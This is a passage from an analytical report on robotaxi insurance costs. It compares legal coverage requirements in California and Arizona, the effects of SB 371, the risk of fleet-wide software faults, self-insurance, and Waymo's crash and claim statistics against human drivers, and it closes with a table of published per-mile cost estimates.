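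A second requirement comes from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether a driverless car may use the roads. *Section 38750* of the California Vehicle Code requires the manufacturer to maintain $5 million in coverage through insurance, a surety bond (a third party's promise to pay) or self-insurance. A company that adds self-driving equipment to another firm's car counts as the manufacturer, so Waymo must meet this requirement, not Jaguar or Zeekr. According to the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2025), a draft of the new rules, this coverage is in addition to the insurance that the vehicle's owner must have. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the final rules still accept all three forms of proof.

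Arizona's rules are simpler. The Arizona Legislature's *Transportation network services; financial responsibility requirements; survey* sets the insurance limits for ride-hailing and does not mention robotaxis. However, Smith and Wansley explain that Arizona applies its ride-hailing law to robotaxis, except for provisions that make sense only for a human driver, so the same limits probably apply to both.

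| State and service | Liability cover | Uninsured-motorist cover |
|---|---|---|
| California ride-hailing, waiting for a request | $50,000 per person and $100,000 per incident for injuries, $30,000 for property, plus $200,000 of excess cover | No requirement in Section 5433 |
| California ride-hailing, request accepted | $1 million | $60,000 per person and $300,000 per incident, with a passenger aboard |
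| California robotaxi | $750,000 as a charter-party carrier, and proof that the manufacturer can pay $5 million | Section 5433 does not apply |
| Arizona ride-hailing, waiting for a request | $25,000 per person and $50,000 per incident for injuries, $20,000 for property | No requirement in the ride-hailing section |
| Arizona ride-hailing, on the way to a passenger | $250,000 | At least $25,000 per person and $75,000 per incident |
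| Arizona ride-hailing, passenger aboard | $1 million | At least $25,000 per person and $75,000 per incident |
| Arizona robotaxi | Probably the ride-hailing limits | Probably the ride-hailing limits |

The $5 million applies to the company regardless of how many cars it runs, so it adds little to the cost of each car in a large fleet, but it could be a burden for a small developer.

Minimum limits are a poor guide to how much cover Waymo needs, because they do not cap what a court can award. According to *SB 371* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Insurance, people usually choose limits to match their wealth, and drivers with few assets choose low ones. A lawyer gains little by pursuing such a driver for more than the policy pays. Waymo has billions of dollars, so a badly injured person has good reason to seek the full value of a claim against the company.

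### SB 371 and the cost of uninsured drivers

Until 2026, California also required $1 million of uninsured-motorist cover whenever a passenger was in a ride-hailing car. Lawmakers chose that figure in 2014, when the industry was new and they had no claims data. On January 1, 2026, a state law, SB 371, lowered the limits to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per incident (Wallack, 2026, *California bill slashes required UM/UIM coverage for TNCs like Uber and Lyft*). The $1 million requirement for liability cover did not change.

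Suppose uninsured drivers injure ten passengers in separate crashes. Six have losses of $30,000 each, three have losses of $150,000 each and one has losses of $800,000. With a $1 million limit, the insurer pays $1.43 million in total. With a limit of $60,000 per person, it pays $420,000, or 71% less.

For the remaining $1.01 million, some passengers can claim on their own car insurance, since around 90% of private policies in California include uninsured-motorist cover, according to the California Assembly Committee on Insurance. Passengers who don't own a car may have to rely on health insurance or bear the loss themselves. The committee cited data suggesting that about 40% of claims would exceed the limits in an earlier version of the bill, which were $50,000 per person and $100,000 per incident.

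SB 371 therefore lowers the platform's premium by more than it lowers the cost of crashes. Uber argued that high limits encourage abusive lawsuits. If Uber is right, part of the saving is real, because some claims will shrink or never arise. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, replied that the costs would shift to hospitals, taxpayers and private insurers. A 2017 study by two state agencies supports their view that uninsured-motorist cover matters. It found that the average claim under this cover was significantly larger than the average liability claim for death and personal injury.

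In California, SB 371 cuts costs only for robotaxi operators' competitors that use human drivers. Robotaxi operators gain nothing directly, because Section 5433 never applied to them.

### Uber's insurance savings

In May 2026 Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, told investors that the company expected to save hundreds of millions of dollars on insurance that year. In Uber's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), he credited its policy teams' work and improved technology. The company had also renewed its car insurance at better rates in March. SB 371 presumably accounts for much of the policy teams' contribution, but he did not say how much each cause saved.

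Krishnamurthy said Uber generally returned such savings to the market, and that riders were seeing better prices. He added that trips were growing significantly faster in Los Angeles, where insurance had been the biggest problem, than in the rest of California or the country. Lower fares would produce faster growth, though other things could also have caused it. Uber has an interest in showing investors and lawmakers that cheaper insurance leads to more rides.

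The savings matter to robotaxi operators because they compete with Uber on price. Every $100 million that Uber passes on to riders would lower the average fare by 10 cents over a billion rides. Robotaxi operators may also benefit if insurers are charging less for vehicles generally, but they have no equivalent of the saving from SB 371.

### When the operator is responsible for the driving

If an Uber driver runs a red light, an injured person usually has to show that the driver was careless. If a robotaxi does the same, the injured person may claim that the operator ran the service badly or that the software was defective. A claim of defective software is a product-liability claim, which can require engineers to examine the software and explain it to a court.

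Legal costs can offset a better safety record. Suppose compensation for an injury is $100,000 in either case, but defending the claim costs $15,000 for a human driver and $150,000 for a robotaxi. Each robotaxi claim would cost $250,000, compared with $115,000 for a human driver, so the robotaxi would need 54% fewer claims to have the same expected losses.

Disputes between companies can add to the cost. *Insuring the In-Between*, an article from the insurance-comparison site The Zebra, explains that an insurer may pay a claim and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or operator. These disputes are a bigger problem when different firms build the car, write the software and maintain the fleet. A company that does all three has nobody else to sue, although it still has to defend itself against the injured person.

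Tesla's sales of Cybercabs to private buyers further complicate how premiums are set. Insurance Thought Leadership's *What Robotaxis Mean for Auto Insurance* suggests that owners who put their cars into Tesla's network might buy liability insurance. Its price will depend on how the owner and Tesla share responsibility for crashes the software causes.

Recorded data can make claims cheaper to settle. California requires a driverless car to save sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and to keep it for three years. If another driver caused the crash, the recording may quickly resolve a dispute over fault. The data can also strengthen a claim when the software was at fault. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, federal investigators found that its system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian.

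#### More expensive cars and repairs

Vehicle damage cover costs more for an expensive car. Suppose crashes destroy one taxi for every two million miles, and the average taxi has lost half its value by the time it is destroyed. The loss is 3 cents a mile for the $120,000 robotaxi and less than 1 cent for the driver's $35,000 car. For a Cybercab at $29,990, the loss would be slightly lower than for the driver's car.

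Minor collisions can also be expensive, because a robotaxi has sensors on the outside. Gary Black's estimate for the Ojai includes $10,000 for sensors. If a typical minor collision destroyed a quarter of them, and the taxi had ten such collisions per million miles, replacing the parts would add 2.5 cents a mile. The operator must also pay technicians to fit and align the new sensors. While the illustrative robotaxi waits for repair, its operator pays about $576 a week in capital charges and earns no fares from it.

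### One fault, many claims

Insurers can offer cover cheaply because most car crashes have little to do with each other. But a software fault can cause related crashes across a company's robotaxi fleet, since every car in it has, in a sense, "the same driver", as Smith and Wansley put it.

If each robotaxi in a fleet of 1,000 has a 5% chance of causing a $100,000 claim in a year, the insurer expects 50 claims costing $5 million in total. If the claims are independent, a year with more than about 64 claims is unusual, so the insurer needs to hold only a moderate reserve.

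If there is also a 1% chance each year of a software fault that causes another 200 claims, the average rises by only two claims a year. That adds 0.3 cents a mile if each car drives 60,000 miles. But in a year when the fault occurs, it costs $20 million. If the insurer sets aside that much capital and needs a 10% annual return on it, the premium must rise by a further $2 million a year, or 3.3 cents a mile, which is ten times the average loss from the fault.

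An operator can reduce this risk by testing updates on a few cars first and stopping the fleet quickly when something goes wrong. Fixing a fault after one or two crashes instead of 200 greatly reduces its cost. Waymo recalled its software after one of its cars hit a pickup truck that was being towed, and again after another hit a telephone pole.

External events can also affect many cars at once. A power cut stopped Waymo's cars across San Francisco in December 2025, as its competitor Tesla (2026) pointed out in a filing with California's regulator. Stopped cars could lead to many insurance claims if other drivers ran into them.

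Insurance may not cover some of the losses from a serious crash. Cruise lost its California permit after a 2023 accident in which a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her as it moved again. The state acted partly because Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and the company later paid a $1.5 million federal fine. Liability cover can pay an injured person, but it does not normally replace the fares a company loses when its whole fleet has to stop.

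### Why self-insurance hides the price

A large company can self-insure, which means it pays for crashes itself instead of paying an insurer to cover them. It sets money aside for expected claims and avoids paying for an insurer's profit and sales costs. In the 15-cent example, it still has 10 cents of expected losses and most of the cost of handling claims. It also has to keep enough money in hand for a year when claims are higher than expected.

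California makes self-insurance easy for established operators. For testing, the 2024 version of the California Code of Regulations' *Certificate of Self-Insurance* required audited accounts showing a net worth of at least $5 million for three years. Smith and Wansley expect that some robotaxi companies may be large enough to choose self-insurance.

Self-insurance makes costs harder to compare because no outside insurer sets the price. A self-insured company estimates what its crashes will eventually cost, and it may have to revise that figure years later. It may also leave out the cost of the capital it holds against a rare disaster. A robotaxi operator that reports only the claims it has paid will appear to have cheaper insurance than one that buys a policy, even if their cars are equally safe.

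Consumer Watchdog (2026), a campaign group that opposed SB 371, reports that Uber funds nearly 95% of its own risk through Aleka, an insurance company it owns in Hawaii, and has accumulated $12.46 billion there. The group accuses Uber of hoarding money to spend on robotaxis. The size of the fund does not prove this, because an insurer needs reserves for past crashes it has not yet paid for. Still, if Uber sets aside more than its claims turn out to cost, it keeps the difference, which riders have already paid in their fares.

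Krishnamurthy said Uber had used the better insurance market in 2026 to transfer more risk to outside insurers, so Uber may now keep a smaller share.

### What insurance costs per mile

Good figures are scarce for both kinds of taxi. The table converts the available figures to a cost per paid mile.

| Taxi | Published figure | Who gave it | Cost per paid mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Los Angeles, May 2025 | 45% of a typical fare | Uber, while lobbying for SB 371 | At least $1.70, if the driver receives $2.08 |
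| San Francisco taxi model, published in 2020 | $9,600 a year | Nunes and Hernandez, academic researchers | $0.27, at 36,000 paid miles a year |
| Robotaxi | No reliable operator figure | | Unknown |

The $1.70 is a minimum because it is calculated as if Uber kept nothing. If insurance takes 45% of the fare and the driver in this example receives the other 55%, the fare is $3.79 per paid mile. If the driver's rate were lower, both the fare and the cost of insurance would be lower.

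Uber had a strong reason to give a high figure, and it chose its most difficult market as its example. The 45% also covers all the insurance that the government requires, so SB 371 could remove only part of it. The figure does not apply everywhere. Smith and Wansley report that drivers in New York receive about 75 to 80% of the base fare, which leaves at most about 25% for the platform's insurance and everything else. Drivers there also pay for some insurance out of their own share.

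The platform's insurance is a cost on top of the driver's pay, so a robotaxi has more than 52 cents a mile to spend where insurance is expensive. By Uber's figure for Los Angeles, ride-hailing insurance costs $1.02 per mile driven, including miles without a passenger. At that rate, the illustrative robotaxi could spend $1.54 a mile on its own insurance, electricity, parts and overhead before it cost more than the driver and the platform's insurance combined.

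Cheaper insurance for human drivers can reduce robotaxis' cost advantage. If Uber's insurance costs in Los Angeles fell by 30% and it passed on the whole saving, its fare would fall by 51 cents per paid mile. A robotaxi operator would save 42 cents per paid mile by replacing a $120,000 car with a $60,000 one.

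## How surrounding traffic changes the premium

A robotaxi that never made a mistake would still need insurance, because other drivers would hit it. If the driver at fault has enough coverage, that driver's insurer pays for the damage. But some drivers have no insurance, some leave the scene, and some have policies too small to cover a serious injury. The robotaxi's insurer then pays part of the loss, so the robotaxi's premium depends on the traffic around it as well as on how safely it drives.

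### Crashes a taxi causes and crashes it suffers

A simple model covers both kinds of crash:

Loss per mile = S × (own-fault crashes per mile + k × crashes per mile caused by others)

S is the average damage to one side in a crash, including injuries and repairs. When the taxi is at fault, its insurer pays S to the other side. When someone else is at fault, the taxi and its passengers suffer the damage, and the taxi's insurer ends up paying a share k of it. This share ranges from 0, where the other driver's insurer pays for everything, to 1, where it pays nothing. The model leaves out damage to the taxi in crashes the taxi causes.

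Suppose S is $25,000 and k is 0.3. In every million miles, a human-driven taxi causes two crashes, and other people cause two more that involve it. A robotaxi causes 0.2, and other people cause 1.6 that involve it, because it avoids some crashes that a human driver would not. The human-driven taxi's losses are $25,000 × (2 + 0.3 × 2) per million miles, or 6.5 cents a mile. The robotaxi's are $25,000 × (0.2 + 0.3 × 1.6), or 1.7 cents. The robotaxi causes 90% fewer crashes, but its losses are only 74% lower.

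| Share of others' damage left with the taxi's insurer (k) | Human-driven taxi, per mile | Robotaxi, per mile | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 cents | 0.5 cents | 90% |
| 0.3 | 6.5 cents | 1.7 cents | 74% |
| 1 | 10.0 cents | 4.5 cents | 55% |

At k = 0.3, other people's mistakes account for 71% of the robotaxi's losses but 23% of the human-driven taxi's. Even software that prevented every crash the robotaxi causes would therefore cut its losses by only half a cent a mile.

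At k = 0.3, the robotaxi saves 4.8 cents a mile, or 8 cents per paid mile, about as much as its operator would save by paying $11,500 less for the car. The premium could fall by less if the insurer adds a larger margin for uncertainty.

### When half the traffic is driverless

As robotaxis replace human drivers, everyone on the road meets fewer careless drivers. Suppose half of all traffic is robotaxis that cause 90% fewer crashes than human drivers. Other vehicles would then cause 55% as many crashes as before, because the human half would still cause crashes at the old rate and the driverless half at a tenth of it. Crashes caused by others would fall from 2 to 1.1 per million miles for a human-driven taxi, and from 1.6 to 0.88 for a robotaxi.

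| Robotaxis' share of traffic | Human-driven taxi, per mile | Robotaxi, per mile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 6.50 cents | 1.70 cents | 4.80 cents |
| Half | 5.83 cents | 1.16 cents | 4.67 cents |
| Almost all | 5.15 cents | 0.62 cents | 4.53 cents |

As more of the surrounding traffic becomes driverless, both taxis become cheaper to insure, and the robotaxi's advantage in cents shrinks slightly. The human-driven taxi saves more because it initially had more crashes caused by other drivers. The robotaxi's percentage advantage grows from 74% to 80% when half the traffic is driverless, but a competitor's fare depends on the difference in cents.

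The table probably understates the human driver's gain. If robotaxis avoid a fifth of the crashes that other drivers would cause, as the example assumes, a careless human driver is also less likely to hit a robotaxi. With half the traffic driverless, the human-driven taxi would cause 1.8 crashes per million miles instead of 2. Its losses would fall to 5.3 cents a mile, and the robotaxi's advantage would shrink to 4.2 cents.

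Robotaxi operators pay for technology that also prevents crashes for competitors such as Uber drivers. This lowers those drivers' insurance costs, but the operators can't charge them for the benefit.

### The cost that drivers impose on one another

Economists call such an effect an externality, meaning a cost or benefit to other people that the price of an activity leaves out. William Vickrey applied the idea to car crashes in *Automobile Accidents, Tort Law, Externalities, and Insurance* (1968). Estimates at the time put the cost of US crashes at $8 billion to more than $12 billion a year, roughly what the country spent on providing the roads. Vickrey complained that economists had paid little attention to who should bear that cost.

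Vickrey considered how much people drive as well as how well they drive. Even a careful driver adds risk to a busy road, because everyone else has one more car to hit. He compared two groups of California highways and found much higher accident rates on the busier ones. His figures suggested that 1% more driving causes about 1.5% more crashes.

That comparison may understate the effect, because engineers tend to build busy roads to a higher standard. To get around this problem, Aaron Edlin and Pinar Karaca-Mandic followed the same states over time in *The Accident Externality from Driving* (2006).

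If a car runs a red light and hits one that has a green light, only one driver is negligent, but the crash would not have happened if either had taken the subway. Each driver's decision to travel therefore adds the damage to both cars, while the average cost per driver is the damage to one car. Courts and insurers divide the bill, but no way of dividing it can make both drivers pay the full amount.

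Their model makes a driver's expected accident cost depend on traffic density:

r = c₁ + c₂D + c₃D²

D is the number of vehicle miles driven in a year divided by the miles of traffic lane. The constant c₁ covers crashes that involve one car, c₂D covers those that need two cars in the same place, and c₃D² covers those that need three. One more driver raises D very slightly, but the increase affects every driver in the state. Added up across those drivers, it costs other people about c₂D + 2c₃D² a year. If all crashes involved one or two cars, each driver would impose on others a cost of about c₂D, which equals their own expected cost from two-car crashes.

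Edlin and Karaca-Mandic estimated the constants from insurance premiums and claim payments in American states between 1987 and 1995. They allowed for lasting differences between states, national trends, weather, hospital costs and the share of young men in the population. They also used the numbers of licensed drivers and registered vehicles to isolate real changes in traffic, because official mileage figures contain errors.

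In California, a typical extra driver raised other people's insurance costs by an estimated $1,725 to $3,239 a year, in 1996 dollars. The average California driver paid $744 for their own liability and collision cover. In North Dakota, where roads are much emptier, the estimate was $10 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The California estimates are imprecise, with a standard error of $1,068 on the highest, and they reflect the cars and roads of three decades ago.

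How well other people drive also affects the premium. *Heterogeneity of the Accident Externality from Driving*, a later study, found that monthly insurance claim costs per vehicle rise with the total number of speeding tickets. This supports the assumption that replacing careless drivers with careful robotaxis lowers everyone's losses.

#### When robotaxis add to traffic

Robotaxis also drive empty, which can make roads busier. Suppose robotaxis replace private car trips one for one until they make up half the traffic. If 40% of their miles are empty, and the private cars they replaced had none, total traffic rises by 25%.

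If every crash involves two vehicles and crashes per mile rise in proportion to traffic, the human-driven taxi's losses would be 7.3 cents a mile, up from 6.5 cents before there were any robotaxis. Traffic growth of about 12% would be enough to cancel the human-driven taxi's savings from sharing the road with safer vehicles. The robotaxi's losses would be 1.5 cents a mile, so its advantage would grow to 5.8 cents.

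For California, the assumption of proportional growth is cautious. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic estimated that 1% more driving there raised insurers' total costs by at least 3.3%, or about 2.3% per mile. But heavy congestion can slow cars enough to make crashes less severe or less frequent. Robotaxis that replace human-driven taxis would add little traffic, since human-driven taxis also drive empty between fares.

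Edlin and Karaca-Mandic suggested a tax on insurance premiums to make drivers pay for the costs they impose, though they did not expect American voters to accept it. They estimated the right rate for California at roughly 200% to 400%. A 200% tax on the expected losses in the first example would triple the robotaxi's advantage, from 4.8 to 14.4 cents a mile, because the tax would be much larger for the human-driven taxi.

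### How fault rules decide who pays

The share k depends heavily on the law of the state where a crash happens. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic sort American states into three groups, and the taxi's insurer pays a different share of other people's damage in each group.

| Rule | What happens after someone else injures a taxi passenger | Effect on k |
|---|---|---|
| Fault (tort) | The passenger can sue the negligent driver | Low if that driver has enough insurance |
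| No-fault | Insurance on the passenger's own side pays first, and the passenger can sue only above a threshold | High for ordinary injuries, lower for serious ones |
| Add-on | Insurers must offer the same first-party cover, but the passenger can still sue | Depends on what the taxi's insurer can recover |

A no-fault state may set its threshold as a sum of money or as a written description of how serious an injury must be. No-fault rules mainly cover injuries, so the driver at fault usually still pays for damaged cars. If repairs made up 60% of the damage with a k of 0.1, and injuries made up 40% with a k of 0.9, the overall k would be 0.42. The robotaxi's losses would then be 69% lower than the human-driven taxi's.

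In a pure no-fault system, k equals 1 because each insurer pays for its own side, whoever caused the crash. Much of the benefit of the robotaxi's careful driving then goes to the insurers of the cars it doesn't hit, so the reduction in the first table falls to 55%.

California and Arizona, where Waymo has driven most of its miles, both use fault rules, but k is still above zero there. For example, 15% of the damage might come from drivers who are uninsured or never found, and another 10% might exceed the other driver's policy limit. If the taxi's insurer spent the equivalent of another 5% of the damage on recovering the rest, k would be 0.3.

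A court may also decide that both parties share the blame. If a robotaxi stops where it shouldn't and a speeding car hits it, the court might put 20% of the fault on the robotaxi. Under a comparative negligence rule, the robotaxi's insurer would pay 20% of the other driver's losses and could recover only 80% of the robotaxi's losses. Under the stricter contributory negligence rule, a party that is even partly to blame generally recovers nothing.

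The premium also depends on the cover a taxi carries. SB 371, which cut uninsured-motorist cover for ride-hailing in California, lowers k for Uber's insurers. If it reduced k from 0.3 to 0.15 for the human-driven taxi, its losses would fall from 6.5 to 5.75 cents a mile.

### What liability claims leave out

Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on the best-known comparison of insurance claims. It covered 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports nine liability claims for property damage and two for injuries over that distance. Those claim rates were 88% and 92% lower, respectively, than those of human drivers in the same areas.

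The comparison group included old cars without modern safety equipment, so Swiss Re also compared Waymo with the latest generation of human-driven vehicles. Waymo (2024) reported that it still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

The injury figure is based on only two claims, whereas human drivers would have had about 25 over the same distance. If claims occur independently, two claims are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 71% to 99%. The property damage figure is more certain because it is based on more claims. Some injury claims are also filed long after a crash, so the count could have risen after the study ended.

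Swiss Re's result is little help in estimating the losses that other drivers cause. If a human driver hits a stopped Waymo, an injured passenger claims against the human driver's liability policy. Waymo's liability insurer may receive no claim, even if another of Waymo's policies pays for repairs or medical treatment. The 88% and 92% reductions therefore apply to the own-fault part of the model. An insurer that also covered damage to the car and injuries to its passengers couldn't apply them to the whole premium.

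### What crash counts add

Crash counts include collisions that other people cause. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses these counts to compare Waymo with human drivers. The study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Its data come from the crash reports that robotaxi companies must send to federal regulators, and cover July 2021 to December 2024.

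Robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while human drivers fail to report many real crashes. To make the two records comparable, three researchers read the description of every robotaxi crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. If at least two of them didn't agree, all three discussed the case. Of 736 crashes across all companies, only 159 met or might have met this standard.

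Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, it was slightly higher than the human rate, based on very few crashes. The study left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

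Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo was the main contributor to five of the 64 crashes and possibly to another five. That gives 0.1 to 0.2 at-fault crashes per million miles, close to the 0.2 assumed in the model. Other people caused about 1.1 per million miles, fewer than the assumed 1.6. With crash rates of 0.2 and 1.1 in the model, the robotaxi would lose 1.3 cents a mile, 80% less than the human-driven taxi.

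#### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's own analysis covers far more driving, 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving any injury, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

The table puts the three studies side by side. The human rates for liability claims follow from Waymo's claim counts and the published reductions.

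| Study | What it counts | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re and Waymo | Property damage liability claims | 0.36 | About 3.0 | 88% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | Injury liability claims | 0.08 | About 1.0 | 92% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Crashes worth reporting to police, any fault | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
| Waymo | Crashes with any reported injury, any fault | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

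The choice of human drivers for comparison makes a big difference. In San Francisco, Waymo compares itself with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27. Waymo raises its figure to account for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area without either adjustment. Waymo's approach may suit a taxi that works downtown, but an insurer would want to check the weighting before cutting a premium by the 90% that Waymo estimates for the city.

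Both studies found a larger reduction in injuries than Teoh and colleagues found in crashes generally. Part of the reason is that robotaxis often have nobody inside, as in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, whereas a human-driven taxi always has at least the driver. Having fewer people aboard lowers an insurer's injury costs whoever is at fault, but it doesn't reduce repair costs.

#### Why one city's record may not fit another

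Jang's analysis shows how hard it is to use these records to set a premium for a new city. He counted 648 crashes in about 116 million Waymo miles between June 2025 and April 2026, an average of 5.59 per million miles. This rate is higher than in the other studies because his count includes more minor crashes. The rate ranged from 2.90 in Phoenix to 10.15 in Austin, although the company and much of the software were the same.

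The real difference between those two cities is probably smaller. Waymo did not publish each city's mileage for that exact period, so Jang split the total by each city's share of Waymo's lifetime mileage, giving Phoenix 40% and Austin 6%. Waymo's later totals imply that Phoenix had only about 26% of the new miles in the four cities in the first half of 2026 and Austin had about 11%, so Jang's split probably made Phoenix look too safe and Austin too dangerous.

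When a city has little data, insurers blend its own crash rate with the average for all cities. A standard formula gave Austin's own record a weight of 12% and Phoenix's 46%, with the rest going to the average. Jang also built a model that gives more weight to data from cities with similar streets, pedestrian numbers and crash histories. For a new service in Boston, the model relied mostly on San Francisco's data and predicted 1.18 crashes per million miles, with a 95% range of 0.14 to 8.28.

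The central prediction looks low, since even Phoenix had a rate more than twice as high. The range is also so wide that an insurer entering Boston would not know whether to expect one crash in seven million miles or more than one every 125,000. The insurer could reasonably charge more at first and lower the premium as local experience builds up.

### Who caused Waymo's crashes

Independent reviews attribute most of Waymo's serious crashes to other people. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. Waymo's driverless cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

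| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Someone hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo itself | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

In 24 of the 48 crashes where a Waymo was hit from behind, it was waiting at a stop sign or red light and could have done little to avoid the collision.

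Earlier reviews by the same newsletter reached similar conclusions. *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* found that Waymo was not at fault in a large majority of 38 serious crashes. *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* covered 45 crashes, and the clearest case of Waymo's responsibility was a front wheel that came off in Austin. An insurer has to pay for mechanical failures as well as software errors.

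All these reviews depend largely on Waymo's own descriptions of its crashes. The company has an interest in looking good, although its cars record more evidence than a human driver could give. Comparable evidence barely exists for its competitors. Tesla removes the descriptions from its public crash reports, and the Chinese government does not publish robotaxi crash data.

#### When caution causes a crash

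When Waymo's cars did contribute to a crash, they had usually been too cautious. In October 2025, one entered a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. After more than two minutes, an SUV tried to drive around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

Nothing hit the Waymo in this crash. The company's comparison with human drivers counts only crashes in which something hits its car, because police data leave out vehicles that weren't hit. The 82% figure therefore excludes crashes like this one, though the people in the pickup could still make a claim against Waymo.

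Such cases also make fault less clear. In San Francisco, another car hit a Waymo that had stopped in a no-stopping zone. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Understanding AI that a court could ask whether it was lawful to stop there, or whether an ordinary taxi would have done the same. If courts applied the stricter test of lawfulness, some crashes that these reviews attribute to other drivers would be partly Waymo's fault, and its insurer would pay more.

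A whole fleet can also stop suddenly in dangerous places, as Baidu's robotaxis did across the Chinese city of Wuhan in April 2026. Some stopped on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

### Do people behave differently around robotaxis?

The model assumes that other people drive and walk around a robotaxi as they would around any other car, but they might not. A driver who expects a robotaxi to brake suddenly might leave more room, while one who expects it to give way might cut in front. Pedestrians might step into the road more readily if they trust it to stop.

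The best clue so far comes from rear-end crashes. According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The 40% figure is based on 13 crashes, and its margin of error is wide enough that there may be no difference.

Waymo's larger data set suggests an even smaller reduction. Its cars had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries through June 2026, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers. The human drivers would have been hit from behind in about half of those 169, or 85. If Waymo's cars run into others 91% less often than human drivers do, they did so in about eight of their 88 crashes and were hit in the other 80. By this rough estimate, other drivers run into the back of Waymo's cars almost as often as they run into the back of human-driven cars.

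That could mean that following drivers behave normally, since a robotaxi can do little about a car approaching from behind. It could also mean that they leave more room, but the robotaxi's sudden braking cancels the benefit. Understanding AI found a few rear-end crashes in which a Waymo may have braked for something that wasn't there. In one, Waymo said its car had stopped after detecting a possible emergency vehicle, which may not have existed.

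Some people may treat an empty car with less care or even attack it. In one of the 78 crashes, an SUV cut off a Waymo and backed into it, then pulled forward and backed into it again. One apparently deliberate crash in 100 million miles would have little effect on a premium, but insurers would have to account for such attacks if they became common.

Passengers may also take more risks without a driver to stop them. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager opened the door of a Waymo travelling at 35 miles an hour and got out as it braked. The car ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

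There is no sign that pedestrians or cyclists are injured more often around Waymo's cars. By the company's figures, its cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with 65. People could still be taking more chances around the cars if the cars react well enough to prevent most of the injuries. To find out, researchers would need to compare robotaxis with ordinary cars on the same streets, measuring how closely drivers follow each and how small a gap pedestrians accept before crossing in front of them.

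A moderate change in how other road users behave around robotaxis would not remove the robotaxi's insurance advantage. Suppose they caused 2.4 crashes per million robotaxi miles, which is 20% more than for a human-driven taxi and 50% more than the model's rate. The robotaxi's losses at k = 0.3 would rise from 1.7 to 2.3 cents a mile, still 65% lower than the human-driven taxi's.

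## What the published cost estimates show

Consultancies, academics and operators have published estimates of a robotaxi's total cost per mile that range from well under $1 to about $16.

In the best-known comparison, Augustin Wegscheider of the consultancy BCG told The Economist in late 2025 that self-driving vehicles cost about $7 to $9 a mile to operate, compared with $2 to $3 for ride-hailing and $1 for a personal car. By those figures, a robotaxi costs 2.3 to 4.5 times as much per mile as ride-hailing.

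In a January 2026 report that Wegscheider co-wrote, BCG puts the initial cost at around $5 to $10 per kilometre (about $8 to $16 a mile). It also reports that average operating costs exceed $8 per kilometre (about $13 a mile) in some markets.

Wegscheider's range of $7 to $9 a mile barely overlaps with the report's range of $5 to $10 a kilometre once both are converted to miles. Wegscheider may have counted every mile a car drives, while the report counts only paid distance. If 60% of miles are paid, $7 to $9 becomes $11.67 to $15 per paid mile, which is within the report's range. The figures would also agree if someone had confused miles with kilometres, since $7 to $9 falls between $5 and $10. Either way, BCG puts the cost of an early robotaxi service at several times that of a human driver.

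| Estimate | Date and place | Published figure | Dollars a mile | Author's interest | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, quoted by The Economist | Late 2025, no place given | $7 to $9 a mile | $7 to $9 | Sells advice to the industry | Called operating cost, treatment of research unclear |
| BCG | January 2026, early services | $5 to $10 per km | $8.05 to $16.09 | Sells advice to the industry | Treatment of research unclear |
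| McKinsey | Undated, typical American city | $8.20 per vehicle mile | $8.20 | Sells advice to the industry | Close to full cost, with central deployment |
| Nunes and Hernandez | 2020, San Francisco | $1.58 to $6.01 a mile | $1.58 to $6.01 per paid mile | Academic | Running cost and profit, no research |
| Pony.ai | February 2026, Shenzhen | 338 yuan per car per day | About $0.61 per paid mile, if rides average 3.6 miles | Operator | Running cost |
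| Ride-hailing, by BCG in The Economist | Late 2025, no place given | $2 to $3 a mile | $2 to $3 | Sells advice to the industry | Not stated |

The Pony.ai figure is the revenue at which the company says a car breaks even, converted at 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

### Adding up the illustrative case

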